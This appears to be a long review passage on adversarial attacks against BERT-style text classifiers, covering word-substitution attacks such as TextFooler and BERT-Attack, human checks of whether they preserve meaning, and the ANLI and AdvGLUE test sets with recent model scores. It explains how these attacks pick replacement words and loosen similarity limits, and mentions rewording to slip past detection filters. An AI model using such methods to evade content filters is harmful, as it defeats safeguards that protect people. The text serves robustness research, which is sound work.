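On reviews and news, BERT keeps about 8 to 14 points more accuracy under attack than the older models, and the attack has to change more words and query the model more often. The attack success rate on IMDb is 85% against BERT and almost 100% against the other two. On SNLI, BERT ends up slightly below ESIM. The older models also differ from BERT in architecture, as they did in the cross-domain experiments, so the modest advantage on reviews can't be credited to pretraining alone.

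BERT's low scores come from a search for word substitutions that fool BERT itself. When Jin and colleagues gave it the altered IMDb reviews that had fooled the LSTM, it correctly labelled 87.9% of them. The LSTM correctly labelled 85.1% of the altered reviews that had fooled BERT, which suggests that the two models mostly fail on different texts. Adversarial examples transferred much better on SNLI, where BERT correctly labelled only 59.3% of those that had fooled ESIM.

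### Other sources of replacement words

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a pretrained BERT to propose replacements that fit the context, which a list of synonyms ignores. The attack ranks words almost as TextFooler does, but replaces each word with a mask symbol instead of deleting it. It then gives BERT the complete sentence and takes the model's most probable words at each position. The original word stays visible at this stage because if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well propose "dog". For sentiment tasks, the attack also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, since BERT readily proposes them.

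| Dataset | Accuracy before | After TextFooler | After BERT-Attack | Words changed (TextFooler / BERT-Attack) | Queries (TextFooler / BERT-Attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 90.9 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 6.1% / 4.4% | 1,134 / 454 |
| Yelp | 95.6 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 12.8% / 4.1% | 743 / 273 |
| AG News | 94.2 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 22.0% / 15.4% | 357 / 213 |
| SNLI | 89.4 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 18.5% / 12.4% | 60 / 16 |
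| MNLI | 85.1 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 15.2% / 8.8% | 78 / 19 |

BERT-Attack lowers accuracy about as much as TextFooler does, with fewer changes and far fewer queries. It also removes part of BERT's lead over the older models. On IMDb, accuracy fell to 10.2% for an LSTM and 11.4% for BERT, although on Yelp it fell to 1.1% for the LSTM and 5.1% for BERT. On MNLI, the attack had to change 21.7% of the words to lower ESIM's accuracy to 9.6%, more than twice the share it changed for BERT. Li and colleagues suggest that ESIM is harder to fool because it encodes the two sentences separately.

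BAE, published in the same year by Siddhant Garg and Goutham Ramakrishnan, also takes its candidates from BERT. *Breaking BERT* (2025), a paper on gradient-based attacks against a tweet classifier, describes BAE as able to insert words as well as replace them. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by sense. The particle-swarm attack uses HowNet, which breaks word senses down into basic units of meaning, and accepts a replacement when one of its senses has the same units as a sense of the original word. It keeps a population of altered texts instead of changing one word after another. Each text moves step by step towards the best version it has reached so far and the best version in the population.

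In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran four of these attacks against the same fine-tuned BERT. They used 1,000 texts from AG News and 1,000 from Yelp, keeping only Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words.

| Attack | Candidates for each word | Limits on the changes | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
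| TextFooler | 50 neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | Word similarity at least 0.5, sentence similarity at least 0.878 | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | None | 65.0% | 92.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 48 suggestions from BERT | Sentence similarity at least 0.2, at most 40% of words | 79.4% | 93.5% |
| BAE | 50 suggestions from BERT | Sentence similarity at least 0.936 | 14.3% | 31.5% |

BERT-Attack and BAE choose from similar sets of candidate words, so most of the difference in their success rates probably comes from BAE's stricter limit on sentence similarity. An attack can therefore have a high success rate because it searches well or because it allows sentences that differ more from the original.

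Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, separated the effect of an attack's search method from the effect of its limits on altering the text. They compared TextFooler with the genetic algorithm from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which repeatedly improves a population of altered texts. TextFooler had achieved a higher success rate on SNLI, 95.8% to 70.0%. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits and ran them against BERT on MR, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often, 95.0% to 91.1%, though it needed over 40 times as many queries. They conclude that TextFooler's higher success rate on SNLI came from looser limits, not a better search.

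### Whether the replacements keep the meaning

The researchers who built the attacks checked their examples with human judges. Jin and colleagues' judges gave the altered text the same label as the original in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. Li and colleagues' judges labelled 85% of altered IMDb reviews correctly, compared with 91% of the originals, but on MNLI their accuracy fell from 90% to 70%.

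Substituting a word changes the correct label more easily in NLI, because a single word can decide whether one sentence follows from another. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the premise describes a kid in a red hat running. "A kid is running" follows from it, but "a girl is running" does not, so a classifier that changes its answer from entailment to neutral is right. Some of BERT's apparent errors on NLI must be of this kind, but they can't account for most of its drop in accuracy, since people still labelled 70% of the altered MNLI examples correctly and BERT fewer than 14%.

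Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes to a text preserved its meaning. They object to earlier studies' comparisons of whole texts because two long texts that differ in a few words look similar to almost anyone. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree", TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before it in half of TextFooler's texts. Judges asked to tell altered sentences from real ones were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one review that BERT had labelled positive, "riveting" became "baffling" and "romantic ride" became "sappy motorbike". BERT then labelled the review negative, which is arguably correct.

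Hauser and colleagues showed crowd workers word replacements, some with a few words of context. Ten workers rated from 1 to 7 whether each replacement preserved the meaning, and it passed if the average was above 5 ("somewhat agree"). In context, 24% of TextFooler's replacements passed, compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. PWWS did much better when workers saw only the two words. WordNet, the source of its replacements, often supplies a word that is related to the original but in a sense that doesn't fit the sentence.

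From these ratings, the researchers estimated how many successful attacks consist entirely of acceptable replacements. If $p(i)$ is the share of attacks that change $i$ words and $q$ is the share of acceptable replacements, the estimate is

$$p(\text{valid attack}) \approx \sum_{i} p(i)\,q^{\,i}$$

For TextFooler, $q=0.24$, so an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, about 6% if it changes two, and about 1.4% if it changes three. Over all attacks, the estimated share that are valid is around 4% for TextFooler and around 1% for BAE, which is why the paper claims that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

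The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. If good replacements tend to occur together, because some texts contain many words with close synonyms, the true share of valid attacks is higher than the formula gives. Hauser and colleagues expect it to be lower, partly because people are less forgiving when several words have changed. They did not ask workers to rate whole texts, so their data can't be used to determine which is correct.

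Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, reached a similar conclusion without human ratings. They examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news texts and found that only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the text. Another 75.4% were synonyms of the word in a different sense, as when "urge" replaces "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". They also checked the candidates available to the other attacks and found an average of 0.22 WordNet synonyms in the right sense among 30 neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, and fewer still among 30 suggestions from BERT.

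WordNet is a strict standard for judging replacements. It lists only one synonym, "commend", for "recommend" in that sentence, though many readers would accept other words. The crowd workers accepted about a quarter of TextFooler's replacements, far more than one would expect from the WordNet counts, but TextFooler's filters also remove some of the worst candidates before anyone reads them.

### Meaning and label

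These studies mostly test whether a replacement preserves meaning, but an adversarial example only has to preserve the correct *label*. Changing "ride" to "motorbike" makes a review absurd and alters its meaning, yet the review can still be obviously positive. The classifier was therefore not necessarily right in the 96% to 99% of attacks that Hauser and colleagues found to change meaning. The two requirements coincide more closely in NLI, where the label depends on exact meaning, than in sentiment classification.

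In *NaturalAdversaries*, Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) ran TextFooler on hate-speech and NLI examples that people had written to fool other models, leaving out any that the classifier already got wrong. Crowd workers then determined the correct labels of the altered texts. The attack fooled a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier on 69% of the texts and a DeBERTa NLI classifier on 57%. These texts are unusually difficult and the samples were small (150 for each attack), but the result suggests that many attacks succeed even when people check the labels.

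The same workers found only 53% of TextFooler's hate-speech examples and 57% of its NLI examples natural. Gabriel and colleagues compared these with new texts by GPT-2, a language model that they trained to write around the words that had most influenced the classifier. In the best version, 73% of GPT-2's hate-speech texts and 89% of its NLI texts passed as natural, but they fooled the classifiers only 21% and 27% of the time. TextFooler's advantage was much smaller on a second NLI classifier that neither method had targeted. Its examples fooled that classifier 46% of the time, and GPT-2's did so 42% of the time. Much of TextFooler's advantage on NLI thus seems to come from fitting its changes to one model.

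### Attacks under stricter filters

Morris and colleagues tested how often TextFooler still succeeds when it may use only replacements that people would accept. They raised the minimum word similarity to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, values they took from human ratings, and added the grammar checker as another filter. The success rates against BERT fell as follows:

| Dataset | Original TextFooler | Stricter filters |
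|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Human ratings of meaning preservation rose to around 4 on all three sentiment datasets, and judges could tell altered MR sentences from real ones only 58.8% of the time. The word-similarity filter caused most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Removing it brought the rate on IMDb reviews back up to 87.1%, while removing the grammar checker raised the rate only from 13.9% to 15.0%.

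With the stricter filters, a BERT model with 90.9% accuracy on IMDb would still score about 78% under attack, far above the 13.6% in the original paper. But BERT should have handled the remaining cases. In one, it changed its label for "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" when "film" became "films".

The measured success rate depends on where a study sets its thresholds for acceptable replacements. Hauser and colleagues object that Morris and colleagues' thresholds also exclude many replacements that their own workers accepted. The 5% to 15% success rate therefore applies to one attack with a restricted vocabulary, and an attacker who could choose among all acceptable replacements might do better. Even under the strict filters, Morris and colleagues' genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often on MR than TextFooler's own search, at 12.0% against 10.6%.

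Hauser and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and also found that TextFooler compares each new text with the previous version, not the original, so a series of small changes can add up to a large one. When they kept the threshold but made TextFooler compare every version with the original, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. With a minimum word similarity of 0.7 and sentence similarity of 0.9, the attack succeeded on 11.6% of AG News items and 25.2% of Yelp reviews. They conclude that BERT is much more robust than the attack papers suggest. Their results support that, but BERT still misclassified a quarter of the Yelp reviews it would otherwise get right, which is a substantial weakness. Having people check each altered text, as was done for the AdvGLUE test set, would avoid having to choose a threshold.

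### Substitutions as a test of language understanding

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, raise a more basic objection that would apply even if every replacement were a perfect synonym. Researchers took their notion of robustness from work on images, where a model should give the same answer for every input within a small distance of the original. One version for text requires the same label for every point within a distance $\epsilon$ of the text's word embeddings. Almost none of these points corresponds to an actual word, so a model can fail on inputs that nobody could type. The other version considers only the points that correspond to words, which amounts to robustness against word substitutions.

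La Malfa and Kwiatkowska consider this second version too narrow. A model that correctly labels "the movie was good" and every variant made by replacing individual words, such as "the film was nice", may still fail on "an enjoyable thriller", which expresses much the same opinion in a different form. The requirement can also be harmful, because if "good" and "bad" are neighbours in the embedding space, a model that gives all neighbours the same label will be wrong about one of them.

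They propose to test linguistic rules instead. A rule turns a text into a set of new texts that exhibit some phenomenon, such as negation, and an ideal judge (in practice a person) rejects any result that no longer fits the task. The correct label may change: "the movie was not good" should get the opposite label from the original. If the model's performance on the task is $p$ and its performance on the texts $S'$ from the rule is $p'$, the model is robust to the rule when

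$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim S'}[p'] \ge p-\tau$$

for a small tolerance $\tau$. Word substitution fits into this framework as one rule among many. In their experiments, models trained to resist substitutions failed on some of the more complex phenomena.

This is a good argument against treating resistance to substitutions as evidence that a model understands language, but a weaker one against studying the attacks. The formula takes an average over the new texts, whereas someone trying to get a message past a filter is looking for the worst case. That person may not care about style either. Morris and colleagues point out that people who download an illegally shared document don't mind wording altered to evade detection, provided that the meaning survives. For a filter meant to catch such documents, the relevant attack success rate is higher than the rate left after a study excludes every ungrammatical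 or suspicious-looking change.

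## Fixed adversarial test sets: AdvGLUE and Adversarial NLI

Researchers also test models on fixed sets of adversarial examples. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, lists Adversarial NLI (ANLI) and AdvGLUE among the representative benchmarks for adversarial robustness. People wrote the examples in ANLI, while programs produced most of those in AdvGLUE. Most examples in both sets were chosen because they fooled BERT or RoBERTa, which lowers those two models' scores and makes them harder to compare with other models.

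### Three rounds of writing against a model

For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to fool a model. A worker saw a short passage (the premise) and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis for which that label was correct. The model then labelled the pair, and the worker saw the probability it gave to each label. If the model was right, the worker could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third broke any tie. Workers earned a bonus for every error the checkers confirmed.

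One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote, "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field." This follows from the passage, but the model labelled it neutral.

After each round, Nie and colleagues added the new examples to the training data, trained a stronger model and asked workers to fool that one.

| Round | Model to fool | Source of the passages | Average tries per passage | Confirmed errors |
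|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large, trained on SNLI and MNLI | Wikipedia | 3.4 | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa, with a fact-checking dataset (FEVER) and round 1 added | Wikipedia | 6.4 | 8.1% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, with round 2 added | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides | 6.4 | 8.6% |

The last column gives confirmed errors as a share of all hypotheses workers wrote. In rounds 2 and 3, the researchers trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt, so workers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy.

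The training set of about 163,000 pairs includes hypotheses that the model labelled correctly, but the test set of 3,200 pairs contains only confirmed errors, so scores on it are much lower. In round 3, workers tried to fool RoBERTa, but its answer matched their intended label for 82.5% of the hypotheses. Its accuracy on the round 3 test set is 20.4%.

### Accuracy on ANLI at its release

The labels in the ANLI test sets are balanced, so random guessing scores 33%. An asterisk marks the model that the workers tried to fool in that round. XLNet is another pretrained transformer from the same period.

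| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0* | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3* | 22.0 | 90.9 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4* | 91.0 |
| BERT | All of the above and round 3 | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 86.0 |
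| XLNet | All of the above and round 3 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa | All of the above and round 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |

BERT scores zero on round 1 by definition, because the test set contains only examples it got wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the same data, got almost half of them right. Workers wrote rounds 2 and 3 to fool RoBERTa instead. When both models had trained only on SNLI and MNLI, BERT scored 3.5 points higher than RoBERTa on round 2 and 6.7 points higher on round 3, although RoBERTa is about 4 points better on MNLI.

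The targeted RoBERTa models score above zero because an example that fooled one copy may not fool another, but they still score well below chance. Nie and colleagues infer that the workers had found weaknesses of RoBERTa models in general, not just of one trained copy.

RoBERTa's final scores on rounds 2 and 3 were little better than those of a model that never saw the premise. Nie and colleagues trained a copy of RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone, and it scored 46.3% and 42.8%, within 3 points of the model that read both. In round 1, reading the premise added 24 points. A hypothesis-only model can do better than chance because the wording of a hypothesis can give away the label. Contradictions, for example, contain more negations.

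ANLI is also hard for models other than those its examples were written to fool. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) tests a small language model that processes sentences as graphs. After training on SNLI, the model scored about 89% on SNLI but 28.5%, 33.0% and 32.8% on the three rounds of ANLI. Further training on ANLI raised these scores to 57.6%, 48.0% and 44.9%. The scores on rounds two and three are almost the same as RoBERTa's, and not far above what RoBERTa scored when given only the hypothesis.

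### Fourteen attacks and three filters

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built AdvGLUE from 14 sources of adversarial text on five GLUE tasks. The tasks are SST-2, MNLI, RTE (a small NLI dataset with two labels), QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question) and QQP (deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing).

Five of the attacks alter words, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack, the particle-swarm attack and TextBugger, which introduces misspellings such as "fo01ish". Three rephrase sentences, and two add distractions, such as a random web address or the words "and true is true". The remaining four sources are existing collections, including ANLI, that people wrote by hand or generated from templates.

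The researchers started from the public development sets of GLUE and attacked three surrogates: a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They then filtered the altered texts in three steps:

1. A text that fooled one surrogate also had to fool the other two.
2. A word-level attack could change at most 15% of the words. For attacks on whole sentences, the researchers kept the texts that an automatic measure judged most similar to the originals.
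3. Five crowd workers labelled each remaining text. At least four had to agree, and their label had to match the original one.

Wang and colleagues did not apply these steps to the distraction and human-crafted examples because they considered those labels valid by design or already checked. These examples make up 1,760 of the 4,978 in the test set.

The filters removed about 90% of the examples. For the word-level attacks, the losses at each stage, as a percentage of all generated examples, were as follows:

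| Task | Did not fool all three surrogates | Too many words changed | Too little agreement | Label changed | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 89.6 |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 94.4 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 90.5 |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 94.6 |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 95.1 |

Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators as well. Their breakdown does not support this, because human annotators rejected only 10% to 14% of the examples and automatic filters removed most of the rest. An example that the filters removed because it fooled BERT but not RoBERTa may still be valid.

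The human check still raises concern about the attacks, because between 53% and 71% of the examples that reached the annotators failed it, depending on the task. These figures may overstate the problem, since requiring an example to fool three models favours invalid ones. If an alteration changes the correct label, any good model will change its answer, and this will count as a successful attack on all three.

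Misspellings survived filtering unusually well on MNLI. TextBugger's success rate afterward was 8.9%, compared with 1.6% for TextFooler, probably because people can understand a misspelled word and still choose the same label.

Wang and colleagues report human accuracy of 85% to 92% on the finished set, depending on the task. They compared one randomly chosen annotator with the majority vote, after removing every example on which fewer than four of the five annotators agreed. The figure means little because this method could hardly produce a result below 80%.

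### Scores on AdvGLUE

The table gives average scores over the five tasks. SMART and FreeLB are training methods that perturb word embeddings, and InfoBERT takes an information-theoretic approach to robustness. The model each method started from is in brackets.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 85.76 | 33.68 | 52.08 |
| ELECTRA-Large | 93.16 | 41.69 | 51.47 |
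| RoBERTa-Large | 91.44 | 50.21 | 41.23 |
| T5-Large | 90.39 | 56.82 | 33.57 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 91.87 | 59.22 | 32.65 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 92.67 | 60.86 | 31.81 |
| SMART (BERT) | 85.70 | 30.29 | 55.41 |
| SMART (RoBERTa) | 92.62 | 53.71 | 38.91 |
| FreeLB (RoBERTa) | 92.28 | 50.47 | 41.81 |
| InfoBERT (RoBERTa) | 89.06 | 46.04 | 43.02 |

Every model tested scores more than 30 points lower on AdvGLUE than on GLUE, so high accuracy on GLUE does not carry over to adversarial text. But newer models generally lose less. DeBERTa beats BERT by about 7 points on GLUE but by 27 on AdvGLUE.

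ELECTRA, also newer than BERT, is the exception. It has the highest GLUE score in the table, but its score drops almost as much as BERT's on AdvGLUE. Its low AdvGLUE average comes from the NLI tasks. It scores 23.0% on RTE, where guessing would give 50%, and 14.6% and 20.2% on the two parts of MNLI. On the other three tasks, it does at least as well as RoBERTa.

Small changes in wording can't explain the whole difference between the two averages, because about 15% of AdvGLUE was never part of GLUE. On the examples from ANLI, DeBERTa scores 22.8% and BERT 13.5%. These sentence pairs are new and cover different subjects, so even ordinary versions might have been harder than MNLI.

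Robust training gives inconsistent results. SMART raises RoBERTa's AdvGLUE average by 3.50 points according to the paper's table (3.71 according to its text) but lowers BERT's by 3.39. FreeLB raises RoBERTa's average by 0.26 points, and InfoBERT lowers it by 4.17.

SMART's improvement comes largely from RTE, which has only 304 test examples. With SMART, RoBERTa's score rises from 45.4% to 70.4% on RTE but falls from 58.5% to 50.9% on SST-2. Over the four tasks other than RTE, RoBERTa with SMART averages about 1.9 points less than RoBERTa alone. FreeLB also raises the RTE score but lowers the score on the first part of MNLI by 19 points. Wang and colleagues searched for good training settings for SMART and FreeLB and kept the best results, which should have favoured these methods. They conclude that robust training brings only incremental improvement, but even that seems to overstate the benefit,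 given how much the results vary between tasks.

### How selection lowers a model's score

Suppose that an attack produces 1,000 altered texts, and that models A and B each mislabel 200 of them, with 120 errors in common. Both models are 80% accurate on the full collection. If a researcher keeps only the 200 texts that fooled A, then A scores 0% and B scores 40%. If the researcher keeps the 200 that fooled B, the scores are reversed. In general, B's accuracy on a test set made from A's errors is

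$$\mathrm{acc}(B \mid A\ \text{wrong}) = 1-\frac{P(A\ \text{and}\ B\ \text{both wrong})}{P(A\ \text{wrong})}$$

The formula's result depends on how many errors the two models share as well as on how good B is. On a task with two labels, B's 40% is worse than guessing, even though nobody chose the texts to fool B. A model can therefore score below chance on such a test set and still have learned something about the task.

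Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the BERT and RoBERTa models in the AdvGLUE table separately from the surrogates, with different random seeds, so the models share many but not all of the surrogates' errors. BERT scores below chance on all five tasks.

Part of the apparent progress from RoBERTa to the newer T5, ALBERT and DeBERTa may come from this selection, since the filter did not require examples to fool any of those three. Selection is less likely to explain RoBERTa's 16.5-point lead over BERT. Each filtered example had to fool one surrogate built from BERT and two built from RoBERTa, so selection should have hurt RoBERTa at least as much. That lead probably reflects a real improvement, unless fine-tuning with a new seed changes RoBERTa's errors much more than BERT's.

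Samuel Bowman and George Dahl raise a related objection, that a model could top such a leaderboard just by making different errors from the surrogates. Wang and colleagues reply that their filter selects weaknesses common to several models, and that ELECTRA, which was not a surrogate, still scores lower than RoBERTa. This shows that the examples are not specific to the surrogates. But RoBERTa is a variant of BERT, so errors common to the two need not be common to all models. ELECTRA's low average also depends on two of the five tasks.

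Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the problem with many more adversaries. They used a method called AFLite to remove the easy examples from four ordinary datasets, including SNLI and MNLI. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on an adversary model's internal representations of the texts. It removes the examples that most of these classifiers get right, then repeats the process on the rest. The researchers used each of 18 pretrained transformers as the adversary in turn, then tested all 18 on every filtered set.

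Filtering with a stronger adversary generally left harder examples. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. After filtering with the strongest adversary, nearly all scored between 35% and 45% and none scored higher, so a few examples could change their order. The ranking varied considerably with the choice of adversary. Almost every model ranked several places lower on a set filtered with its own pretrained model, and none ranked higher.

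Filtering also left a higher proportion of examples with disputed labels. Five annotators had labelled each validation example in MNLI and SNLI, and they agreed less often on the examples that remained after filtering with stronger adversaries. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. AdvGLUE guards against disputed labels in its human-checked examples by requiring four matching votes. In ANLI, an expert examined 500 development examples from each round and found ambiguous or debatable labels in 3% to 4% of them.

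Phang and colleagues also tested models trained on SNLI and MNLI on ANLI itself. In rounds 2 and 3, most models scored around chance, only the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance. This fits the selection effect, but they draw no strong conclusion because only two of the models they tested had been adversaries when ANLI was built. They advise researchers to test a wide range of models and not to judge a test set's difficulty by the adversary's score.

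### Recent language models on ANLI

Large language models now do much better on ANLI than RoBERTa did, but their scores remain well below 100%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight of them using instructions and no examples:

| Model | ANLI, average of three rounds | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2 | 88.9 |
| GPT-4o | 71.4 | 81.5 |
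| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6 | 80.7 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6 | 89.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7 | 74.2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6 | 67.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4 | 88.8 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 56.1 | 87.8 |

The RoBERTa scores come from two models, a large one trained on ANLI and other NLI data and a smaller one trained on MNLI. Grok 4.7 was the only model that reasoned before answering, so the other scores may understate what current systems can do. It was also tested on only the first 400 examples of each task.

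Grok 4.7 scores higher on ANLI, the adversarial test, than on MNLI, the ordinary one. A fine-tuned model learns MNLI's conventions for what counts as neutral from the training data, but a prompted model can get them wrong. ANLI was designed to be difficult for BERT and RoBERTa, and the examples they misclassified are not necessarily the hardest for a model that reasons.

Round 3 is still difficult for smaller models. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested six open models with up to 30 billion parameters on it. Without examples, their macro-F1 scores ranged from 45.5 to 61.5. The best score with examples was 66.8, which Gemma 3 27B reached with 24 examples. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that even Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did not exceed 70% on the development set for this round.

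### What a high score on an old test set shows

The evidence does not suggest that pretraining on ANLI's labelled examples has inflated scores much, although the examples have been public for years and memorisation could explain a high score. Madaan and colleagues trained two models and compared their accuracy on all test examples with their accuracy on those that did not overlap with the pretraining data. They found virtually no inflation on five NLI benchmarks. The test was weak for ANLI because almost every example shared at least one eight-token sequence with the pretraining data, so very few examples without overlap were left to compare.

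Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public pretraining data of OLMo 2 and found the premises of 72% of the examples in ANLI's round 1 and 71% in round 2, as expected for premises taken from Wikipedia. Long hypotheses appeared in only 1% to 4% of cases, and a model can't memorise an example's label without seeing its hypothesis. These searches can't detect whether a developer used ANLI's training examples for fine-tuning.

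A high score on ANLI is at least better evidence of reading the text than a high score on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all nouns from the examples and measured how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remained. Models that answered directly, including fine-tuned RoBERTa, kept 36% to 72% of that accuracy on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Many MNLI examples evidently contain clues that remain without the nouns, such as a negation in the hypothesis, and ANLI has fewer of these.

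To rule out memorisation, they also built 368 new examples from recent Wikipedia text. Two language models outside the test wrote most of the hypotheses, and volunteers checked the labels. When the nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on examples in MNLI's style than on examples written without MNLI's usual clues. This suggests that the difference between MNLI and ANLI comes from the clues rather than memorised answers. But the new examples weren't written to fool the models, so they can't replace an adversarial test.

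Scores for recent language models on AdvGLUE are scarce. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, uses a successor called AdvGLUE++, built by applying attacks such as TextFooler and TextBugger to SST-2, QQP and MNLI. AdvGLUE's test set is hidden to prevent contamination, but most of its texts are altered versions of examples in GLUE's public development sets. The alterations are small and should leave the label unchanged. A language model that had memorised the original examples might therefore recognise the altered ones and give the right answer, and a search for exact copies of AdvGLUE would not detect this.

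Even without contamination, a high score on either set shows only that a model avoids errors that earlier models made. For example, BERT correctly classified most of the IMDb reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool an LSTM, but not those altered to fool BERT itself. A language model that scores 90% on AdvGLUE could be just as vulnerable to a new attack aimed at it.

Nie and colleagues anticipated this problem and proposed collecting new rounds of ANLI as models improved. They also suggested comparing models by the share of hypotheses that caused confirmed errors, provided that the writers are equally skilled and the passages equally difficult. That share was 18.3% for BERT and 8.6% for the RoBERTa models of round 3. A current language model's accuracy on the old test sets cannot be compared with these rates, but a new round of writing against that model would produce a comparable one.

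## The same models under both tests, and the effect of model size

RoBERTa scores 16.5 points higher than BERT on AdvGLUE, a fixed set of adversarial examples. But when Yoo and Qi ran new attacks against both models, RoBERTa often did worse than BERT, although it was more accurate on every new domain they tried. Yoo and Qi's results come from ordinarily fine-tuned models, which they used as baselines in a paper mainly about a method of adversarial training. Few papers report both accuracy on new domains and robustness to attacks for the same models.

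### BERT and RoBERTa on new domains and under attack

Yoo and Qi fine-tuned each model separately on IMDb, MR, a sample of 30,000 Yelp reviews, and SNLI. They measured its accuracy on another dataset for the same task, then ran six attacks on 1,000 test texts from the training domain. TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and the particle-swarm attack came from earlier papers. Yoo and Qi designed the other two, A2T and A2T-MLM, which need less computation, for use during training. A2T takes its replacement words from counter-fitted embeddings, as TextFooler does, but with strict limits meant to keep the altered texts valid. A2T-MLM takes them from a pretrained BERT.

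Each cell shows BERT's figure first and RoBERTa's second. The bottom six rows are attack success rates, so lower is better for the model.

| BERT / RoBERTa | IMDb | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain accuracy | 94.0 / 95.3 | 85.4 / 87.5 | 96.3 / 97.3 | 90.3 / 91.6 |
| Cross-domain accuracy | 92.1 / 94.1 (Yelp) | 90.6 / 93.4 (Yelp) | 88.3 / 91.9 (IMDb) | 73.3 / 77.7 (MNLI) |
| TextFooler | 85.0 / 95.2 | 91.6 / 94.4 | 55.9 / 74.5 | 97.5 / 96.7 |
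| PWWS | 87.5 / 96.6 | 82.1 / 83.8 | 67.9 / 77.9 | 98.5 / 98.2 |
| BAE | 60.5 / 65.5 | 52.6 / 56.4 | 37.8 / 44.4 | 76.7 / 75.6 |
| A2T-MLM | 76.6 / 81.5 | 37.7 / 40.9 | 47.1 / 53.2 | 77.9 / 78.6 |
| Particle swarm | 43.8 / 34.8 | 81.6 / 88.0 | 40.3 / 35.7 | 92.1 / 90.6 |
| A2T | 42.9 / 34.3 | 20.9 / 18.6 | 25.4 / 19.9 | 53.3 / 48.4 |

RoBERTa is more accurate than BERT on the new domain in all four pairs, by 2.0 to 4.3 points. It also loses less accuracy when the domain changes. Averaged over both directions between IMDb and Yelp, BERT loses 4.9 points and RoBERTa loses 3.2.

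TextFooler nevertheless succeeds more often against RoBERTa on all three sentiment datasets. The difference is largest on Yelp, where RoBERTa is one point more accurate than BERT before the attack. Multiplying each model's original accuracy by the share of attacks that fail gives an accuracy under attack of about 42% for BERT and 25% for RoBERTa.

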